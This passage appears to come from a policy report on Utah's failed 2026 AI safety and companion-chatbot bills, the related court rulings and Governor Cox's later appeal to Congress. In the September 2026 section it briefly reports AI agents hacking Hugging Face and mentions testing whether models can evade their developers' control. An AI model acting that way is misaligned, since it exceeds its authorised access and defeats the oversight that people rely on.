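
### The order against Utah's social media law

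Utah has already lost once with a law meant to protect children online. On 10 September 2024, Judge Robert Shelby blocked the state's Minor Protection in Social Media Act at the request of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. The act required age checks and private default settings for minors, and banned features such as autoplay on their accounts. Utah saw these as product design rules.

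Shelby's ruling in *Zoulek v. Hass*, which also covers NetChoice's case, rested mostly on how the act defined a social media company. The definition required, in part, that the site let users "interact socially." He concluded that this probably distinguished social speech from other speech, such as shopping or news, and so regulated by content. Because all of the act's operative rules relied on the definition, he applied strict scrutiny to the whole act and found that Utah was likely to fail. A NetChoice release quotes him as observing that parents could use other methods, including parental controls and web filters.

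The state appealed to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah. The court heard argument on 20 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Social Media Law Appeals Panel Ponders 'Covered Websites'* (2025). The state's lawyer, Erin Middleton, said the definition described a site's structure and applied "no matter what appears" there. Judge Jerome Holmes replied that content and function "aren't binary," according to Welsch's *Utah urges court to reinstate social media law for minors*. The appeal was still pending on 30 December, when the Utah Attorney General's Office tried to distinguish a similar Louisiana ruling in its *Appellants' response to Appellee's Rule 28(j) letter re NetChoice v. Murrill* (2025). No decision appears to have followed by early December 2026, which would leave Shelby's order in force.

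His reasoning would make HB 438 harder to defend, because the bill defined companion chatbots by the kind of relationship they offered. A company could argue that this definition singles out companionable speech, just as the earlier act singled out social speech. HB 286 instead defined most of its targets by computing power and revenue, which don't depend on what anyone says.

Appeals courts elsewhere have recently been more favorable to states. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 for an Ohio law requiring parental consent, with Judge Eric Clay calling the requirement "a marginal burden," according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reported that Ohio still could not enforce the law in August. In October the Eleventh Circuit sided with Georgia over a law requiring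 platforms to verify ages and obtain parental consent for users under 16.

The Georgia ruling relied on another part of *Moody*, which requires anyone asking a court to strike down an entire law under the First Amendment to examine the law's full range of uses and show that a substantial number are unconstitutional compared with the legitimate ones. NetChoice had not even listed all of its members that the Georgia law covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). This rule would help Utah defend a chatbot law with some valid uses and some doubtful ones, but a company could still challenge a particular use or return with better evidence.

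### Disclosure duties as compelled speech

HB 286 raised a First Amendment problem because it would have made companies speak. Governments often require businesses to disclose facts, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Court allowed a state to require advertisements to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service, as long as the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply that lenient test to a notice about abortion that California wanted pregnancy centers to post.

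It is unclear how much of a safety plan is purely factual. Whether a company hired an outside evaluator is a fact, but its estimate of how likely its chatbot is to hurt a child is a judgment on a controversial subject. This distinction mattered in two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a duty to assess and reduce the risk that online services would expose children to harmful material. Neither ruling would bind a court in Utah, but HB 286's child protection plan closely resembles the duty blocked in *NetChoice*.

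Utah could reply that its plan addressed injury, death and severe emotional distress rather than offensive ideas. The duties on catastrophic risk were even safer legally, because few people would think a company was taking a side in a public debate by describing how it protects model weights from theft. Companies would have sent incident reports to a state office, which could have kept them confidential, so the companies would not have had to deliver the state's message to customers.

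That last point separates HB 286 from warning-label laws, which have fared badly. The Fifth Circuit struck down the health warnings in a Texas law, though the Supreme Court later upheld the law's age checks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. In a 2026 challenge to Minnesota's mental health labels for social media, NetChoice argued that the state was turning companies into "mouthpieces," according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*.

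Colorado also lost in a federal trial court over a law requiring platforms to discourage young users. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting Colorado's appeal, but Colorado later dropped the appeal, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026). The foundation had filed a brief opposing Colorado.

The bill's whistleblower protections would have been the easiest part to defend, because they mainly regulated how employers treat their staff. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that when a law regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, the Court has sometimes applied a standard close to rational basis review.

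### Conditions on federal grants

The federal government can often pay states to do what it cannot order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require states to violate the Constitution. The offer also cannot be so large that it amounts to compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress had crossed that limit by threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding, often more than a tenth of its budget, if it refused to expand the program.

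Utah would have had trouble showing that the threat to its broadband money was coercive. Its whole award under the federal program was about $317 million, roughly 1 percent of one year's state budget, and the December order threatened only the part not meant for building networks. That is far closer to the highway money in South Dakota v. Dole, where the Court upheld the funding condition, than to the Medicaid money in NFIB v. Sebelius, where it found the threat coercive.

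The other limits would have helped Utah more. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to extend internet service and attached no condition about state AI laws, so Utah could argue that it had no clear notice of one. The link between rural broadband and a developer's safety plan is also weak, though the administration could say that AI depends on fast internet connections. In *Dole*, Congress itself had written the condition. When Trump tried in his first term to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2018 that he could not do so without authorization from Congress.

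These arguments would apply equally to HB 286 and a chatbot ban, since they concern the funding condition, not the state law. If Congress attached a clear AI condition to a modest new grant program, Utah would probably have to comply or do without the money.

### What the Justice Department has done

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The task force cannot suspend a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a slower process, in which the Commerce Department refers a law to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction.

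The Justice Department began by joining an existing case. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on 30 June. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department moved to intervene two weeks later with its own complaint, and that the court allowed it. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that this was the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law.

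The complaint argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by pushing developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology," a remark quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The equal protection argument would not work against HB 286, which had no rules on discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, so it is safer to credit the department as a whole for joining the lawsuit.

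Permission to intervene did not settle whether Colorado's law was constitutional. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), the state had already repealed its rules by mid-July, and a court normally has no reason to rule on a repealed law.

In August the department backed xAI again, this time in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," the making of fake nude images from ordinary photographs. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party. This case is closer to Cox's example, and it suggests that the department may also oppose state laws on sexual content. But nudification involves images of real people, and a ban that covers adults cannot rely on *Ginsberg*.

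In November the Justice Department created a different AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving the technology (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated job is to police misuse of AI, not to challenge state laws.

### How far the prediction holds

Cox's strongest assumption was that Trump could not overrule Utah by himself. He was also very likely right that the current justices would uphold a ban on chatbots that give minors sexually explicit material, if Congress had not preempted it. Six of them joined the 2025 opinion that reaffirmed *Ginsberg*, and the pork decision resolves most of the concern about effects in other states.

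Cox's prediction becomes doubtful once a law covers romance, flirtation or emotional manipulation, or makes all adults prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot. Utah might win such a case, especially if the challenge were broad and supported by little evidence, but it would be asking the Court to go further than it did in *Ginsberg*. HB 286's whistleblower rules and confidential incident reports would probably have survived, its public plan on catastrophic risk had a reasonable chance, and its child protection plan could have gone either way. A clear preemption statute from Congress would have defeated any of these laws, even though protecting children is a traditional state interest.

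No court had a chance to rule on HB 286 because it never became law. Federal courts decide actual disputes between parties with something at stake and do not give advice on bills. No company had to publish a plan or risk a fine under the bill, so none could show an injury. Utah could not have sued over the White House memo either, since the state's legislators remained legally free to ignore it.

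## What happened to Utah's bills, and why

Utah's legislators could have passed HB 286 over the White House's objection, but the House never voted on it. HB 438, Fiefia's bill on companion chatbots, passed the House almost unanimously, then lost in the Senate on the next-to-last day of the session.

### How far each bill got

HB 286 became public on 19 January, the day before the session opened, and a House committee heard it on 27 January. Fiefia presented it with Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor who campaigns for AI regulation, and Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list ten people who then testified. Seven supported the bill, most of them from organizations concerned with children and technology. Two opposed it, May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute and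 Andrew Wood of TechNet. All eight committee members present for the vote, including Fiefia, recommended the bill, and two were absent.

The bill came up for its House vote on 5 February, and the House postponed ("circled") it the same day. Almost four weeks later, on 3 March, it went back to the Rules Committee. That move probably reflected the calendar more than any new decision, because under the Utah Legislature's schedule the House may not consider its own bills after the session's 42nd day, which was 3 March. On 6 March the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the words that would have given it legal force, and filed it with the bills that had not passed.

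| | HB 286 | HB 438 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | 8–0 on 27 January | 8–1 on 12 February |
| House floor | Circled on 5 February, no vote | Passed 68–1 on 20 February |
| Senate committee | Never reached | 5–1 on 2 March |
| Senate floor | Never reached | Failed 12–15 on 5 March |
| Filed as not passed | 6 March | 6 March |

According to the Utah Legislature's bill history, the House circled HB 286 on 5 February, a week before the date on the White House memo, and the bill never left the House. The Better Utah Institute's tracker gives the same dates and shows no Senate stage. Three news reports contradict this record. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* says the memo came "just days" before the motion to circle the bill. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* says the bill stalled in the final days of the session, and Broadband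 Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate. The error about the Senate may have arisen because the White House sent its memo to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader.

On the last day of the session, Axios' *What we're watching on the last day of the legislative session* (2026) still described the bill's fate as uncertain. The House's deadline for its own bills had passed three days earlier.

### The AI bills that passed

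Utah lawmakers filed a record 1,015 bills in 2026 and passed 541, according to *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long 'Groundhog Day'* (McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues, 2026). Nearly half of all bills failed, so a bill's failure alone is not evidence of outside interference. Several AI bills passed.

The main one was HB 276, Rep. Ariel Defay's bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. Defay told colleagues in February that the bill would require large technology platforms to get a person's consent before their tools generated an intimate image of that person, and would let the person withdraw consent later. Platforms would also have to disclose how an image or video had been altered. The House passed the bill 66–0, the Senate passed it 23–3 with changes, and the House accepted those changes 66–0 (PRIA, 2026). Cox signed it on 24 March (LegiScan,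 *Artificial Intelligence Modifications*, 2026).

Two days later Cox signed S.B. 256, which the Utah Governor's Office's *Gov. Cox takes action on remaining bills* (2026) lists as "Identity Protection Modifications." This is probably the Cullimore bill that Cabrera described in February. That bill clarified that defamation law covers AI-generated content and recognized people's exclusive right to their own identity in non-commercial material. It also set out a way to show damages if defamatory content stays up more than ten days after a complaint.

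The legislature also passed HB 320, which changes the rules for the state's AI office and its learning laboratory, according to the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* adds HB 273, a bill on classroom technology, to the AI measures that became law. (The same list wrongly shows HB 286 as having passed the House.)

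These laws deal with what people and companies do with AI, and none of the available descriptions mentions safety plans for frontier models. They fit the approach that Cullimore and Cox had favored since 2025. HB 438 also fit that approach, so its defeat is harder to explain than HB 286's.

### The campaign for HB 286 and the case against it

Supporters of HB 286 tried to revive it after the memo became public. In their letter to Cox and legislative leaders, the parents of ParentsRISE! called the bill "the bare minimum." They blamed social media companies for their children's deaths and wrote that, with AI companies, they were "watching the same deadly cycle begin again." Axios reported that other advocates paid for billboards in Utah attacking David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser.

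Fifty Republican state legislators from 22 states, including thirteen from Ohio, signed the protest letter to Trump dated 3 March. Utah's two signers were Sen. Heidi Balderree and Rep. Paul Cutler, who had voted for HB 286 in committee and sponsored HB 320. The legislators praised Trump's wish for American leadership in AI but asked the White House to stop blocking state bills and work with states instead. They described state action as "fully consistent with conservative principles." Opposition to the White House's campaign thus extended well beyond Fiefia, but the letter came too late for HB 286 because it went out on the last day the House could take up its own bills.

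Critics had argued against the bill before the White House wrote its memo. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute thought Fiefia's two bills rested on speculative fears, and he warned that they could violate the First Amendment by controlling what information people get from AI. He told Deseret News that the state should focus on "equipping Utah residents to make informed decisions." That advice is sensible for adults choosing among products, but it helps parents less if they don't know what their child is typing. It also doesn't help with the larger dangers the bill addresses, such as the theft of a model, because residents can do nothing about them even if they are well informed.

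On 28 January, the day after the committee vote, more than 40 groups asked Congress to override certain state AI laws for a limited time. The signatories of Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) included the Abundance Institute, NetChoice and the R Street Institute. The groups argued that a few states could set national standards, which "undermines democratic accountability" because people elsewhere never voted for those legislators. They also said consumers pay for compliance through higher prices. The temporary override would give Congress time to write a lasting framework, and existing laws would continue to apply in the meantime.

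Although the letter does not mention Utah, its point about accountability applies to HB 286, because people elsewhere would read the same plan that was published for Utah. But the groups did not say how long the pause should last or what would happen if Congress wrote no law. A pause with no end date gives its supporters little reason to finish the national law that is supposed to replace it.

### What the polls measured

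Both sides claimed to speak for ordinary people, but only the bill's supporters had polls of Utah voters. In January, Public Opinion Strategies surveyed Utah voters for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that had endorsed HB 286. Deseret News reported that more than 90% supported every component of the bill and around 80% did so strongly. It also reported that 78% wanted lawmakers to prioritize AI safety bills, 71% worried that the state would regulate too little, and 61% opposed Trump's order against state AI laws. The newspaper did not publish the sample size or question wording.

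The sponsors wanted the bill to pass, so the poll's wording matters. People might answer differently after hearing that safety plans could slow American companies in a race with China, which was the objection legislators had to weigh. The 61% figure is more useful because it measures Utah voters' willingness to disagree, in a real dispute, with a president most of them had voted for. It is still a majority, but it is much lower than 90%, which suggests that support for AI rules shrinks when Trump opposes them.

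The Institute for Family Studies, which also supported HB 286, surveyed 6,200 voters nationwide, including more than 500 from Utah, enough for a margin of error of about four points in the state if the sample was random. The institute reported in a Deseret News opinion piece that more than 70% of the Utah voters wanted AI companies held "seriously liable" if their systems badly damaged infrastructure or people used them to cause serious harm. It also said that Trump voters in Utah preferred candidates who hold AI companies accountable. But HB 286 was mainly about disclosure and would not have made companies pay for harm their models caused, so the survey is evidence that many voters distrusted the industry but not that they wanted this bill.

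Even a careful poll would not have measured how much voters cared. A legislator can safely disappoint a large majority on an issue few people will remember when they vote in November, especially if the alternative is angering the White House.

### Why the Senate rejected HB 438

HB 438 failed in the Senate, where it got 12 of the 15 votes it needed. The Better Utah Institute lists two senators as absent, so the bill would have failed even if both had voted yes. It should have been the easy bill to pass, since Cullimore was its Senate sponsor, House Speaker Mike Schultz had promised that the House would "for sure" move it forward, and only one House member had voted against it on the floor.

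The opposition had appeared in committee three days earlier. Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to restrict AI "companion" chatbots aimed at children* (2026) reports that a representative of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, agreed with the aim of protecting young people but wanted more time, objecting that parts of the bill were vague, too rigid and "difficult to operationalize." Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, replied in effect that the definition was narrow. It covered chatbots that simulate a relationship and are built to keep the user engaged, and the bill had a safe harbor for products such as customer service bots.

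On the floor, opponents warned that the definition could still cover chatbots used for education or access to mental health care, according to Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026). Software wrote both of these summaries, and the committee one misspells Fiefia's name, so they are weak evidence of what any individual senator thought. But Cullimore gave a similar explanation the next day, telling McKellar and colleagues that lawmakers could not resolve some last-minute industry concerns.

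The objection had some merit. A tutoring program that remembers a lonely student and asks about her day could closely resemble a companion, and Utah had spent two years encouraging companies to build AI for teenagers' mental health. To address this, the final text covered only products presented as mainly for companionship. A senator could still have worried that it would cover a therapy app that advertised a continuing relationship with its users.

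Senators also had little time to check the final text. Three new versions of the bill appeared on 5 March. The Utah Legislature stamped the last at 7:35 that evening, and the Senate voted on it before adjourning that night. The sponsors had already made concessions. The House version required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, and the final version required them every three hours. These concessions evidently did not satisfy enough senators, and a newly rewritten bill is easy to vote against when its sponsor can bring it back the next year.

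Politics may also have played a part, since Fiefia was running against a sitting senator, Dan McCay, and needed votes from McCay's colleagues, but none of the reported explanations mentions this.

### What stopped HB 286

The best evidence that the White House stopped HB 286 is how differently the House treated it and HB 438 after 12 February. The bills had the same sponsor and strong committee votes, and both concerned chatbots and children. The White House memo criticized HB 286 but didn't mention HB 438. Eight days later, the House passed HB 438 by 68–1 and left HB 286 circled. Schultz had told reporters that week that the House would keep studying HB 286 because he could understand the administration's concerns. Postponing a bill for study about two weeks before a session ends usually means it won't pass that year.

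Melissa McKay, an advocate who had testified for the bill, also blamed the memo, and Pluribus News called the bill one of the "first apparent casualties" of the White House's effort. Unlike Schultz, the bill's supporters had an obvious interest in blaming outsiders for its failure.

The memo cannot have caused the House to circle the bill, because the House did so a week earlier. White House officials were calling Fiefia in the first half of February, but it is not clear whether they had started before the 5th or whether Casey Snider, the majority leader who made the motion, knew of any calls. He may have wanted more time to gather votes or change the wording. So the White House may not have stopped the bill initially, but it probably kept the House from taking it up again.

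The bill also faced serious opposition inside Utah. Cullimore, who had influence in the Senate, voiced doubts about regulating development three weeks before the memo. But he also told Deseret News that the bill could "conflict with the intent of the executive order," so even in January, part of his caution came from Washington. By March, legislative leaders were saying that too much regulation would drive innovation away, a view they could have reached without the White House.

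The defeat of HB 438 is the strongest reason to doubt that HB 286 would otherwise have become law. The Senate rejected a narrow consumer protection bill that its own majority leader sponsored, so it would probably have been harder on a broader one that he distrusted. The memo may have made senators nervous about AI bills in general, and McKellar and colleagues suggest a connection when they write that chatbot bills stalled after the White House's letter. But the Senate passed the deepfake bill 23–3 the day before it rejected HB 438, so it was still willing to regulate AI companies.

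In the same session, the legislature defied the Trump administration on another issue by banning prediction markets, just after Trump's chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had threatened to fight such bans in court. Opposing gambling is easy in Utah, whose constitution prohibits it, but there was no comparable consensus on frontier AI. White House pressure seems to have worked on HB 286 because important legislators already had doubts about the bill.

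Without the White House's opposition, HB 286 would probably have received a House vote and quite possibly passed there. Its chances in the Senate look worse than even, at least without amendments removing some of the duties on developers. The White House probably determined when and how the bill failed, but the bill might have failed anyway.

### What Cox could have done

In Florida, a governor's support was not enough to get an AI bill past a legislative leader who agreed with the White House. Governor Ron DeSantis openly backed an "AI Bill of Rights" with safeguards for students and vulnerable adults. The Florida Senate passed it 35–2 in early March (Russon, 2026, *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*). But House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up, saying the federal government should take the lead. Axios reported that he shared the White House's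 view of state AI laws.

It is clearer why the bill failed in Florida than in Utah, because Perez explained his position and the bill had already passed one chamber by a wide margin. Perez may have opposed state action anyway, in which case the White House supported his position more than it dictated it. Utah's leaders opposed state action less consistently, letting HB 286 lapse but pushing a chatbot bill of their own.

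Cox could have lobbied members for HB 286, in public or private, or threatened to veto bills that legislative leaders wanted. After the session, he could have called a special session and put either bill on the agenda. No published account shows him doing any of this for HB 286. The announcement of his final bill signings lists two vetoes and two line-item vetoes without linking any of them to AI. Private lobbying could have gone unreported, but a governor who wanted to save a bill under attack from Washington would normally have said so.

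Cox's administration did more for HB 438 than for HB 286. Boyd spoke at the Senate committee's hearing on HB 438, as did Margaret Busse, the head of the Department of Commerce, who described companion chatbots as a priority for the state's AI office. The January minutes for HB 286 list no one from the governor's office or the department. This contrast is better evidence of Cox's priorities than his remarks in Washington, though officials may have had practical reasons for missing the earlier hearing.

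After the session, Cox came close to criticizing HB 286. In an interview reported in PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026), he said he broadly agreed with the federal government and that states should not regulate AI in ways that prevent its development. "Too many states and some bills even here have tried to stifle that innovation," he said. He named no bill, but he probably meant HB 286, since Utah's leaders had made the same complaint about it. He may also have been trying to repair relations with the White House once the bill had failed. Either way, the comment is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had been quietly fighting for HB 286.

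He counted the failure of HB 438, however, among his frustrations and said that the White House itself wanted states to do everything they could to protect children. "That didn't pass, but that's okay," he said, adding that Utah could work on the bill between sessions and pass it the next year. On the last night of the session, he had called it the best in his 14 years, crediting lawmakers with money for homelessness, a ban on cellphones in schools, and early literacy. He had pushed for those measures, and a governor can get only so much from a legislature in 45 days.

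Fiefia told KSL that he would also use the months between sessions to refine HB 286 with the industry. When the legislature meets in January 2027, he will be in the Senate, which rejected his chatbot bill.

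## What Cox wants from Congress

After the session, Cox complained that some Utah bills tried to stifle AI development. By September 2026, he was asking Congress for rules on AI developers that overlapped a good deal with HB 286. He had wanted Congress to act long before that, and he had always defended the states partly on the grounds that Congress had failed to act.

### A preference for a working Congress

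At the Salt Lake City AI summit on 2 December 2025, Cox said he "would much prefer that we had a Congress that could actually pass a bill." He added that if Congress was not going to function, "then the states must act," and promised to fight for their ability to do so, Cabrera reported. Deseret News summarized the speech less conditionally, saying Cox wanted Congress to act nationally but Utah would move ahead regardless.

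If states regulate AI only because Congress has not, their role ends once Congress passes a law, even a weak one. But a federal law is no reason for states to stop if regulating AI is properly their job.

On AI in general, Cox feared that a hodgepodge of state laws would cost the country its lead, and he treated state action as a fallback if Congress failed to act. He set no such condition for protecting children, and called a sexualized chatbot "the government's business" without asking whether Congress had dealt with it first. That position is weak as a legal claim, since Congress can displace state child protection laws too. It makes more sense as advice to Congress about how to use its power.

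His condition also doesn't cover the possibility that Congress debates AI and deliberately leaves the industry alone. Some Republican leaders in Congress regard restraint as the right policy, but Cox speaks as if inaction were always failure.

Cox had some reason to doubt that Congress was functioning. In June 2025, he said several members of the US House had told his team they voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Deseret News. He was also one of the seventeen Republican governors who asked Congress to drop the moratorium. In their letter, published by the Republican Governors Association, they also invited Congress to adopt measures like Utah's disclosure law, describing them as changes "that every state, and Congress, should get behind."

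Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, held a similar view. He objected to Trump's December order but said he supported "a singular national framework" if Congress passed it after full debate, according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*.

### The White House's framework of March 2026

The December order had told Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a four-page outline instead of a finished bill. National Governors Association's *In Summary* divides its recommendations into seven areas:

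- **Children:** parental controls, age checks that protect privacy, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm.
- **Communities and infrastructure:** protection for household electricity customers from the cost of data centers, faster federal permits, action against AI scams, and enough technical skill in national security agencies to evaluate advanced models.
- **Intellectual property:** no interference while courts decide whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, but possible licensing schemes and rules on digital replicas of people.
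- **Free speech:** a ban on federal officials pressing AI companies to change lawful content for ideological reasons.
- **Innovation:** programs that relax rules for experiments, as Utah's does, and reliance on existing regulators and industry standards in place of a new federal AI rulemaker.
- **Workforce:** AI training through existing programs, and research on how the technology changes jobs.
- **Preemption:** a federal override of state AI laws that impose undue burdens.

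Under the last heading, states could not regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalize developers when someone else used a model to break the law. They would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection, their control over zoning and data center locations, and their rules for AI in state government. The NGA read the document as showing "a preference for a larger federal role in setting baseline AI policy" that still preserved some state authority, but took no position on whether that balance was desirable.

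The framework's ban on state regulation of AI development is very close to the line Cox drew in 2025. It would have ruled out most of HB 286's duties on catastrophic risk. But the framework would leave states less power over products than Cox wanted. It would spare "generally applicable" state laws on child protection, but a law written only for companion chatbots, like HB 438, may not qualify. The December order's exception for child safety was worded more broadly. If Congress adopted the narrower phrase, Utah might keep its old laws against harming minors but lose the power to write the new chatbot law Cox said he wanted. Under the framework, Congress would protect children itself.

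Others preferred the idea of a single federal standard to the White House's proposal for one. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told NPR that one federal standard would be better than fifty state ones but that the proposal was too weak to replace what states were doing. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thought the proposal was better than the ten-year moratorium, which he had found "really, genuinely scary." Sen. Marsha Blackburn said she was in touch with the White House about her own, much longer bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Fiefia doubted that anything would come of it, saying that Congress was in gridlock and that "they not only will not act, they can't act."

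### The interview and the letter of September 2026

By the time Cox returned to the subject, AI was causing much more alarm. AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX then called for a global slowdown in development.

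On Sunday, 13 September, Weijia Jiang of CBS asked Cox what the federal government should be doing. Cox wanted it to have "a much bigger role than the role that they're actually playing," according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that morning that nobody should panic and that Congress should resist imposing a moratorium. Cox said Johnson need not worry about Congress failing to act, because "that's kind of all they do." He called the Hugging Face incident very concerning and said that Congress should "at least have a conversation."

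Jiang asked whether he had raised this with other Republicans. Cox said his staff had contacted a couple of members of Utah's delegation in the previous 48 hours, and they shared his concerns. "I think our thinking on this is kind of moving for sure," he said in a longer extract in KYMA's *Utah governor on AI, mail-in ballots, gas prices and national debt* (2026). He believed the chance of an "existential event" was growing much faster than anyone had projected. He wanted officials and companies to work together, as he said they did in Utah. He was still not asking for a moratorium or for "shutting things down," and he conceded that government often gets these things wrong.

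His open letter followed on Monday. It asked Congress for a national framework with four main elements, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*:

- mandatory reports of safety incidents;
- protection for employees who raise concerns;
- independent evaluation of the most advanced models;
- a block on selling China the components it needs for AI.

The letter also urged the leading AI laboratories to "ensure model capability does not outpace controllability," and asked leaders in other states to promote the "pro-human AI" Cox had advocated since December. In a social media post the same day, he said he was asking for "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI." He still wanted America to build the world's most advanced AI, as long as people stayed "firmly in control."

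Cox also asked Congress to restrict exports to China, presumably of advanced chips. He had earlier cited competition with China as a reason not to burden American developers, and now he cited it in support of export limits. The two positions are compatible, because a country that slows its rival can adopt safety rules at home with less risk of falling behind. But the request put him at odds with an administration that critics had already attacked for loosening chip controls.

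### How Trump and congressional leaders responded

That Monday, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," which he said the country already had. He said the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased nobody but China. The lines KSL quotes do not mention Cox, and Trump seems to have been responding to general alarm about AI. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, adds that Trump called the concerns a "HOAX."

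The claim about existing power is the most serious part of this argument, since hacking is already a crime and federal agencies can investigate companies without a new statute. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and they first have to learn that something happened. A duty to report incidents is meant to address that problem. Relying on the president's judgment also leaves companies without a rule that will outlast the president.

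Leaders in Congress were less dismissive than Trump but not much more eager. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on Monday that he was open to "light touch" regulation. Johnson planned to meet AI executives but had said that companies were primarily responsible for safety. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted to go further. Two days after the letter, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (Mondeaux, 2026) described Congress as unsure whether or how to step in.

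Gehrke called Cox the latest governor to ask for a national framework, and a photo caption with the story said Republican governors were joining Democratic ones in urging federal guardrails. That makes the letter less of a personal break with Trump than it might seem.

### The letter beside HB 286

Two of Cox's four requests match main parts of the Utah bill that had failed six months earlier.

| Cox's request to Congress | What HB 286 would have done |
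|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of safety incidents | Required large developers to report within 15 days |
| Protection for employees who raise concerns | Protected employees of all frontier developers |
| Independent evaluation of the most advanced models | Made large developers describe their use of outside evaluators, without clearly requiring them to hire any |
| A block on key components for China | Nothing |

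Cox's letter seems to go further than HB 286 on evaluation. Fiefia had dropped a mandatory outside audit from the bill, but Illinois kept a version of that idea. According to Levy, the Illinois bill required developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they were following their own policies. Cox asked for evaluation of the models themselves, which could mean testing whether a model can help build a weapon or evade its developer's control. It is unclear whether he wanted this to be compulsory, because KSL's summary uses the word "mandatory" for incident reports.

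Export controls were never a realistic subject for HB 286, because trade with foreign countries is a federal matter.

Cox's reported requests leave out the rest of HB 286, including its central duty to publish safety plans and follow them. News accounts of his letter include no size threshold, deadline, penalty or agency to receive the reports. So he endorsed some of the bill's main ideas without endorsing the bill. A federal law could meet his requests and still be much tougher or much weaker than HB 286.

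### Whether Cox changed his mind

Cox could say that he had been consistent. He had thought since June 2025 that differing state rules on AI would hold the country back, and he called for a national framework in December 2025. By that reasoning, the duties in HB 286 were reasonable but belonged in federal law, so it was right to request them from Congress in the letter.

This explains part of the record, but not his speech at the December summit. In Cabrera's version, Cox said that government should not tell companies how to develop AI, and he did not limit that to state governments. Nine months later he wanted a framework for "the development of frontier AI." The milder report of the speech, in which he opposed only heavy-handed rules, is easier to reconcile with the letter, since a requirement to report incidents does not dictate how to train a model. But Fiefia had defended HB 286 on the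 same grounds in January, and Cox gave it no public support then.

Cox's view of the danger from AI changed. In June 2025 he and Busse warned about overreaching AI proposals, some of them driven by "existential concerns." By September 2026 he shared those concerns and said his thinking was shifting.

Cox once held that government should leave AI development to the companies and rely on encouragement. He now seems to accept light rules on development, set by Congress, while leaving the regulation of products mainly to the states. In his reported remarks, he has not asked Utah to regulate frontier developers, and he has not withdrawn his claim that a state may act when a company sells a harmful chatbot to children.

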